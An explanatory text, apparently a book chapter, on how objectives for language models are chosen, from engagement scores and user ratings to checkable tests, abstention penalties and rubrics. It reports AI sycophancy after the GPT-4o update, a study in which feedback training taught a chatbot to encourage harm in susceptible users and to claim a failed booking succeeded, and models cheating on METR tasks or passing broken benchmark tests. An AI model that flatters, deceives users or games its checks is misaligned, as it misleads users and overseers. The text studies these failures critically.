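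The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels. At each turn the program used best-of-n with four draws, scoring each draw by the estimated probability. The team evaluated the method with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do.

With 12 million training examples, this score made the average conversation 51% longer than with no selection. A score that predicted whether the user would ask for a different reply added 21%. One that predicted a rating of at least three stars out of four added about 10%, and one that predicted four stars added 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Since 84% of ratings were four stars, a top rating carried little information. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding poor replies matters more than seeking the best-rated ones.

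Conversations also grew longer with more search, by 6.9% with eight draws instead of four and by 13.6% with sixteen. But adding an artificial delay of one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. The team stayed with four draws as a compromise.

A separate test followed new users for thirty days and compared three scores with no selection:

| Event that the score predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
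|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The score that lengthened conversations most did least to increase retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but length is clearly a poor substitute for retention here. One possible reason is that a confusing or incomplete reply can lead people to send another message.

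The paper's abstract claims a gain in length of up to 70%, but the largest gain in any single test is 54%, and part of that came from using a different chatbot. In a few places, the letter X appears where a result should be. More importantly, the team measured engagement and assumed that it reflected enjoyment. That assumption may be fair for an entertainment app, but it has little bearing on advice.

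### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta used an explicit rating. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, or "love reaction", to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart, then used it as one of three rewards in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The other two rewards were for helpfulness and safety, as judged by annotators. Unlike Chai's method, this training changed the language model's weights, although each training step also drew four replies and learned from the best.

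They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically solid but small in absolute terms, amounting to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

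The goodbyes are a side effect of how people use the heart, which they often give at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the trained models tended to end conversations. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Chai's score, though also called a measure of engagement, favoured replies that kept the conversation going.

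Replies also became more cheerful. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The team found that the heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They also found that it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with return visits. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation may exist because people who already like the product are more likely both to give hearts and to return. The most heavily trained version raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, by the same relationship this increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

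### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised poor ideas, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

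OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. Neither post reports an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is uncertain.

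User behaviour also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return each day to the version that OpenAI later withdrew, according to four employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful before testing them on users. Choosing among candidate models is itself a search, and in this case return visits and immediate approval pointed to the same bad choice.

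In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful. Return visits are easy to count, but the post gives no way to measure whether people did what they came for, which is close to the goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that its newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo included the aim of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

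A business target can affect which model a company releases, even though it is different from a training reward. OpenAI was under commercial pressure in the autumn of 2025. ChatGPT's growth slowed that season after a user backlash against GPT-5 and increased competition, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

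### Different replies for susceptible users

An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to simulate users who talked with a chatbot and gave its replies positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the conversations with the best and worst feedback, and repeated the process several times.

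In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt drawn to something harmful, such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to do the harmful thing. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while it still gave everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

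The size of the susceptible minority matters little if the chatbot can identify its members. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that a harmful reply earns a thumbs-up from 90% of them and 10% of other users, while a sound reply earns one from 40% and 60%. If the chatbot must treat everyone alike, the sound reply earns more thumbs-ups, 59.6% against 11.6%. If it can tell the two groups apart, it earns the most by giving each group the reply that group prefers. The average is then 60.6%, so the company would see its ratings rise by one percentage point.

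Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not flag the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

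Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed a minority of them to reward harmful replies. The study shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how common they are among real users. The risk could also arise without training. Chai's and Meta's scores both depend on the earlier conversation, so they can rank the same two drafts differently for different people. A best-of-n program using such a score could therefore pick the harmful draft for a susceptible user, if the model sometimes produces one.

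### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

The case for these objectives assumes that people's reactions to a reply show how well it serves them. Their reactions show this only if they know enough to judge the reply, the system has not shaped what they want, and they react after the consequences are clear.

Users can judge some aspects of a reply better than others. They can tell when it is dull or off the subject, and OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The Chai results also suggest that signs of dissatisfaction are especially useful, since the score based on requests for a different reply improved retention more than the score based on conversation length. But users can also be dissatisfied because a reply tells them an unwelcome truth. In the booking simulation, they tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted an error, so lying got better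 feedback. The correct answer, "No", also disappoints the user on warfarin.

It is harder to establish whether people's wants are independent of the system. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, some users protested that its successor was cold by comparison. According to Fortune (2026), about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of daily users, still used the old model every day. Their loyalty is consistent with two explanations. They may have learned from long experience what they valued in a chatbot, which OpenAI had failed to see, or months of agreeable conversation may have created the attachment.

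Heavy use is also weak evidence of benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may talk to chatbots more, so the finding does not show that the product harmed them. But a company that judged how well it served people by their hours of use would have concluded that it served this group best.

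Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the reply, for example by taking the ibuprofen or submitting the essay. OpenAI said this kind of short-term feedback was the main reason its update failed.

### Asking later, or asking better

A developer could avoid relying on early reactions by asking for ratings later, which is most useful when bad advice usually leads to a visibly bad result. If ChatGPT asked the warfarin user for a rating a month later, E would fall below B only if more than 29% of the people who had liked E changed their minds. That is unlikely, since most of them would never notice any harm.

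Retention is also slow to measure. To measure day-30 retention, a company has to keep the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days, and the result applies to the chatbot as a whole rather than to any particular reply. Han and colleagues predicted changes in hearts across ten models, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes, but they warn that retention is much harder to predict. Developers therefore look for quick signals that correlate with slower ones. The best evidence that this can work is Chai's thirty-day test, in which more users returned when the score was based partly on requests for a different reply than when it was based on continued conversation alone.

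That approach improves the prediction of return visits, but a flattering chatbot can also bring people back, as OpenAI's A/B test suggests. Longer horizons could make manipulation worse, because the system has more opportunity to influence the user before the feedback arrives. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

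Reflective feedback would have users judge a reply later and with more information. A company might show users how the advice turned out, or what an expert thought of it, and then ask whether the reply had helped them do what they came for. There is little evidence yet on whether this works. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and in August it wrote that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results in either post.

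A more modest use of user feedback is to choose which conversations to test a model on. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI tested its GPT-5.5 Instant model on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. The test measured accuracy rather than user approval. The new model also asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in casual conversations, and an objective based on conversation length might well have discouraged that change.

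Reflection would probably help the user on warfarin, who would be unlikely to approve of E after reading a warning about the two drugs. But to show that warning, the system would need information about the interaction, which it could use to reject E before the user saw it.

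## Checkable correctness

That information could come from a published table of drug interactions. A program could look up warfarin and ibuprofen, find a warning, and reject every draft that fails to advise against combining them. The objective is then a check, which gives each output y to a prompt x one of two scores:

c(x, y) = 1 if y passes, and 0 if it fails

Research on language models relies mostly on three checks. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program extracts the final answer from the output, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the known one. For code, unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier steps by permitted rules.

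Passing means different things for different checks. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. A formally verified proof covers every case of the theorem, but whoever translated the question into the formal language may have stated the wrong theorem.

In the warfarin example, B, C and D pass, while the refusal and the wrong "Yes" fail. A single sample passes 45% of the time, and a pool of four contains at least one passing draft 91% of the time. The check is a clear improvement on likelihood, which favours the refusal, and on thumbs-up ratings, which favour the "Yes". But B, C and D all get the same score. A program that picks at random among passing drafts returns D, the fullest answer, only about 24% of the time, because the check doesn't cover warning signs.

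This check is also inexact. A program that searches for a phrase such as "do not combine" would reject good advice that is worded differently. A language model could instead judge each draft by its meaning, but it would make its own mistakes.

### Exact checks and learned verifiers

Developers can check a model's final answer against the correct one only if they already know the correct one. They can therefore use this check to train and test a model, but not to choose among several drafts when a user asks something new. Unit tests and proof checkers work on new problems if somebody has written the tests or stated the theorem.

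In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to solve school mathematics problems and sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each new problem, they used best-of-n, sampling 100 solutions and keeping the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. This way, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that gave a single answer.

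A verifier's score is meant to be the probability that a draft is correct, unlike a reward model's score, so a program can also use it to detect when every draft in the pool is probably wrong.

The same experiments showed a weakness of learned verifiers. Accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter system drew more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. If each solution is correct with probability p, a pool of n contains a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which never falls as n grows, so accuracy would not have fallen with a perfect check. With a learned verifier, each extra draw is another chance for a wrong solution to get a high score. Cobbe and colleagues reduced the problem by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions to choose the final answer. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions and about the top thirty of 3,200.

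They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse signs of quality. Yet in one of their hand-picked examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, an error the exact check could not catch.

### Why developers like checks

Checks are cheap because a computer can run a test suite thousands of times with no rater to pay. They are also fairly consistent, although some tests give different results on different operating systems. Most importantly, a confident tone, a pleasing conclusion or an extra paragraph doesn't raise the score. Wen and colleagues' models, for instance, misled people far less often when trained on true correctness than when trained on predicted approval.

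These advantages have made checks a standard training signal for reasoning and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The GRPO training described earlier, which raised one model's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 78.5%, is an example of RLVR.

Scores on programming benchmarks, which also rely on checks, have risen. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best result rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. On the 731 public tasks of its intended successor, SWE-bench Pro, the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These figures don't isolate the effect of training against tests, and audits of both benchmarks have made the scores hard to interpret.

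### A test suite is a specification

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a public software project in which a developer reported a fault and someone fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it can't see. The project's developers wrote most of these tests for their own solution. To build the Verified set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

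Many bad tests survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%, so that correct solutions could fail:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of implementation that the description did not require. One suite imported a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed.
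- In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description never requested. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

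GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems whose tests seem nearly impossible to pass from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't require. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so a pass could reflect memorisation rather than skill.

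OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, automated reviewers working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the benchmark's public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The flaws include overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review did so in 4.1%.

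An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures also count tasks with incomplete tests, which are broken but easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to between 23% and 25%, closer to the audit's range.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It might have met unstated requirements by luck, memorised them, or submitted incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

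A specification also has to cover how a model may reach its result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

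| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. METR does not consider any of the estimates robust, partly because leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

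### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

If a check rejects correct drafts during a search, the program has to generate more drafts, but if it accepts a wrong one, the user may receive it.

Suppose tests accept half of the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones. On a problem where 20% of drafts are correct, 71% of the drafts that pass are correct. On a harder problem where only 1% of drafts are correct, 9% of those that pass are correct. Drawing more drafts makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't change either percentage. A passing result is therefore less reliable on hard problems, where people are most likely to draw many drafts.

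Errors in the check used for training may merely slow learning or may push it in the wrong direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this with a single number J, the share of correct outputs that pass the check minus the share of wrong outputs that pass. If J is positive, training drives out wrong answers and the errors mostly just slow learning. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the outcome changed at J = 0, as predicted.

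By that standard almost any sensible test suite is good enough, since it only needs to pass correct code more often than wrong code. But real suites make systematic errors. A suite that misses a mistake will miss it every time, so the error doesn't average out over many attempts as random noise does. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of training problems, in which between 25% and 28.5% of the examined tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

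Suppose that correct programs pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 5%, so that J is 0.85. If the 5% consists of one type of mistake that always passes, that mistake earns a higher average reward than correct code. Training would then favour it even though J is well above zero. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive general conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They also prove that the data from training generally cannot show which passes are false, since false and true passes earn the same reward. They propose auditing some outputs for true correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

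### The score for "I don't know"

Most checks also reward guessing over admitting ignorance, even when they never misjudge an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence after training meant to prevent it, and that a main reason is scoring that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. They asked one model three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its criteria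 may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and make errors cost points. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points (the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering then has an expected score of 0.6 points if the model is 90% sure, but −0.6 if it is 60% sure, in which case it should decline. With t = 0, there is no penalty for errors, as in the usual grading.

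Several scoring systems create the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − t, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer scores 0.15 and an error scores −0.85. *I-CALM* (2026) tells the model that it will score 1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining if the model's confidence q satisfies q − (1 − q) > 0.4, or q > 0.7.

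The change can reverse the ranking of two systems. In the warfarin example, if the stock refusal counts as "I don't know", a single sample scores 0.45 on average under ordinary grading, and a system that always refuses scores 0. At t = 0.75, a single sample averages 0.45 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.30, so always refusing scores higher. A search that returns B would score 1 under either rule.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because no model can do best under every unstated penalty unless it is always right. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few separate tests for invented facts would have little influence while the main scores still reward guessing. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the question and the user. The rule applies the same penalty to a wrong "Yes" about ibuprofen,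 which could cause a serious bleed, and a needless "No", which means choosing another painkiller.

### Do models follow the rule?

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that an incentive does not ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the proposal, tested four frontier models. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a system that never answers.

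Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a weaker response in smaller open models. The study tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, a higher threshold made the models decline slightly less often, when it should have made them decline more often.

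Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it under the rule. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy was not the only reason they failed to follow the threshold. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46 on this test, but its decisions about real questions still barely changed with the threshold.

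One remedy is to have a separate program decide whether to answer. It estimates the probability that the model's answer is correct and returns the answer only if the estimate exceeds t. Moon based the estimate on the model's own judgement of its answer, adjusted to match how often the model was right on questions with known answers. The program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly outscored instructing the model to say "I abstain", but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects, the program did worse at 0.75 than never answering. The method therefore needs questions that have known answers and resemble those users will ask.

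Training may be the better remedy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. GRPO draws a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are abstentions and half are wrong. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. After the division, an abstention counts as +1 and an error as −1 at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty is lost. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so most of the training carried little information about the threshold.

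He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. The scaling doesn't change the point at which answering has a higher expected reward than declining. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to respond to the threshold, but the result falls short of the stated aim, because a user who asks for 90% accuracy gets 81% on average across the eight benchmarks.

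### Essays, advice and research

These experiments all use questions with short, checkable answers, but parts of longer work can also be checked. IFEval, one of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey, uses programs to check whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. Programs can also check whether a quotation in an essay appears in its source, or whether the code behind a research paper reproduces the reported numbers. Such checks don't establish that the essay's argument is strong or that the paper's question is worth answering.

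The threshold rule is awkward to apply to longer text. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is only 36%, so at t = 0.75 the model should refuse to write the biography, even though on average 19 of the claims would be true. To meet the threshold, each claim would need a 98.6% chance of being true. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide which claims matter, and a model could gain points for trivial ones.

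For professional work that tests can't cover, OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. The grading relies on human judgement again, with its costs and biases, and OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive. Such a review would be too slow for a search over sixteen drafts, which would need a model to predict the grade or written criteria to replace the review.

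Advice falls between these cases. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen is well documented, so a developer can write a check for it and discard A and E with some confidence. But the developer can't use a drug table to determine whether this user needs D's warning signs or would stop reading before reaching them.

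## Turning a vague goal into written criteria and a score

A pharmacist who thinks the warning signs matter can make them a written criterion for the answer and decide how many points they are worth. A list of such criteria with their points is called a rubric, and a person or a program uses it to grade an output. A criterion can be anything a reader can judge, such as whether the answer explains the risk clearly, even if a program can't verify it exactly.

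The grader is usually an LLM judge that reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the score as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that answer y meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion that a program verifies, this reduces to the exact check described earlier.

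### From "be helpful" to a number

Suppose a company wants its assistant to be helpful. For medical answers, it first decides that "helpful" means safe, complete, practical and brief. Any quality it forgets, such as kindness, won't affect the score.

It then turns these qualities into criteria. Completeness becomes "gives the warning signs of bleeding and says when to seek help". A grader can apply this criterion, but it covers only part of what completeness might mean. For example, an answer gets no credit for asking whether the user has already taken a tablet.

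Next, a judge grades each draft. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how well a draft meets a criterion, so one vague sentence about bruises earns the same points as a clear list of symptoms. The judge can also get the verdict wrong.

Finally, the company adds up the points:

| Criterion | Points | A (refusal) | B or C ("No", with the reason) | D (longer B) | E (wrong "Yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
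| Advises against the combination | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names the risk of bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests an alternative | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives warning signs and when to seek help | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Is brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 1 |

D wins by 13 points to 11. If the company leaves out the criterion about warning signs, B wins by 11 to 10, and the user sees B instead.

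Adding up the points also hides which criteria an answer failed. An answer that advises against the combination, names the bleeding risk and is brief gets 9 points. An answer that names the bleeding risk, suggests paracetamol, lists warning signs and is brief also gets 9, even though it never tells the user to avoid ibuprofen.

The refusal and the dangerous "Yes" tie at 1 point because no criterion penalises false reassurance. About 9% of pools of four drafts contain only these two answers, so the rubric cannot rank the refusal higher. Taking away 5 points for calling the combination safe would break the tie.

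### LaMDA's three qualities

Google's chatbot model LaMDA chose among its own drafts by criteria of this kind. The first version, which had only learned to predict text, sampled 16 replies and returned the one with the best score based on likelihood and length. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, replaced that score with predictions of how people would rate each reply. The program discarded any draft whose predicted safety was below a threshold, then returned the one with the highest value of

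3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Researchers added qualities to the list as they noticed poor replies with high scores. A sensible reply makes sense in context and contradicts nothing said earlier. By that standard alone, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70%, more than some large dialogue models. Google researchers therefore added specificity. "Me too" fails this test because it would fit many conversations. Better models then began to pass both tests with dull replies, such as advice to throw a ball by picking it up and throwing it, so the LaMDA team later added interestingness.

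Five crowdworkers labelled each training reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three said yes. The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other qualities because that worked well in its tests, so a fall of 0.1 in the probability that a reply is sensible cancels a rise of 0.3 in the probability that it is interesting.

The formula has no term for truth, so a confident "Yes" about ibuprofen could rank highly because it makes sense in context and is specific to the question. Thoppilan and colleagues dealt with facts separately, by training the model to look up claims with a search tool and rewrite its draft. In the finished system, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. For the warfarin question, only this lookup or the safety filter could have stopped E.

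### From general principles to criteria for each question

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, used the same list of written principles for every request. A language model chose the reply in each pair that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human raters' judgements of harmlessness in training. A general principle takes little work because someone writes it only once. But it doesn't include specific facts, so the model must already have learned that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin to pick the less harmful answer about ibuprofen.

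OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) puts that knowledge into the criteria. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades replies against the criteria.

To test the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that many conversations share. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, but a grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the measurement on a sample of 3,000 replies and got 0.707, so the result is at least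 reproducible.

Physicians agree with GPT-4.1 about as often as they agree with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the source of the disagreement in 60,896 physician judgements. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Most cases had only two graders. If each had independently marked criteria as met at random 77% of the time, they would have disagreed in about 35% of cases, so physicians agree somewhat more often than they would by chance.

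Differences in how strict the physicians were explain little of this disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases and from how individual physicians responded to them. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Fuller questions might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing context explained only about 3% of its variation.

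A better judge can't remove this loss. If two physicians disagree about whether an answer "explains the risk clearly", the judge can match only one of them, and its rating decides which draft the user gets.

### Rubrics as a training signal

Hiring physicians to write criteria is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had language models write them. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

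Compared with training on the judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA. Both figures are relative gains. A further experiment trained on HealthBench's own questions and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
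| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

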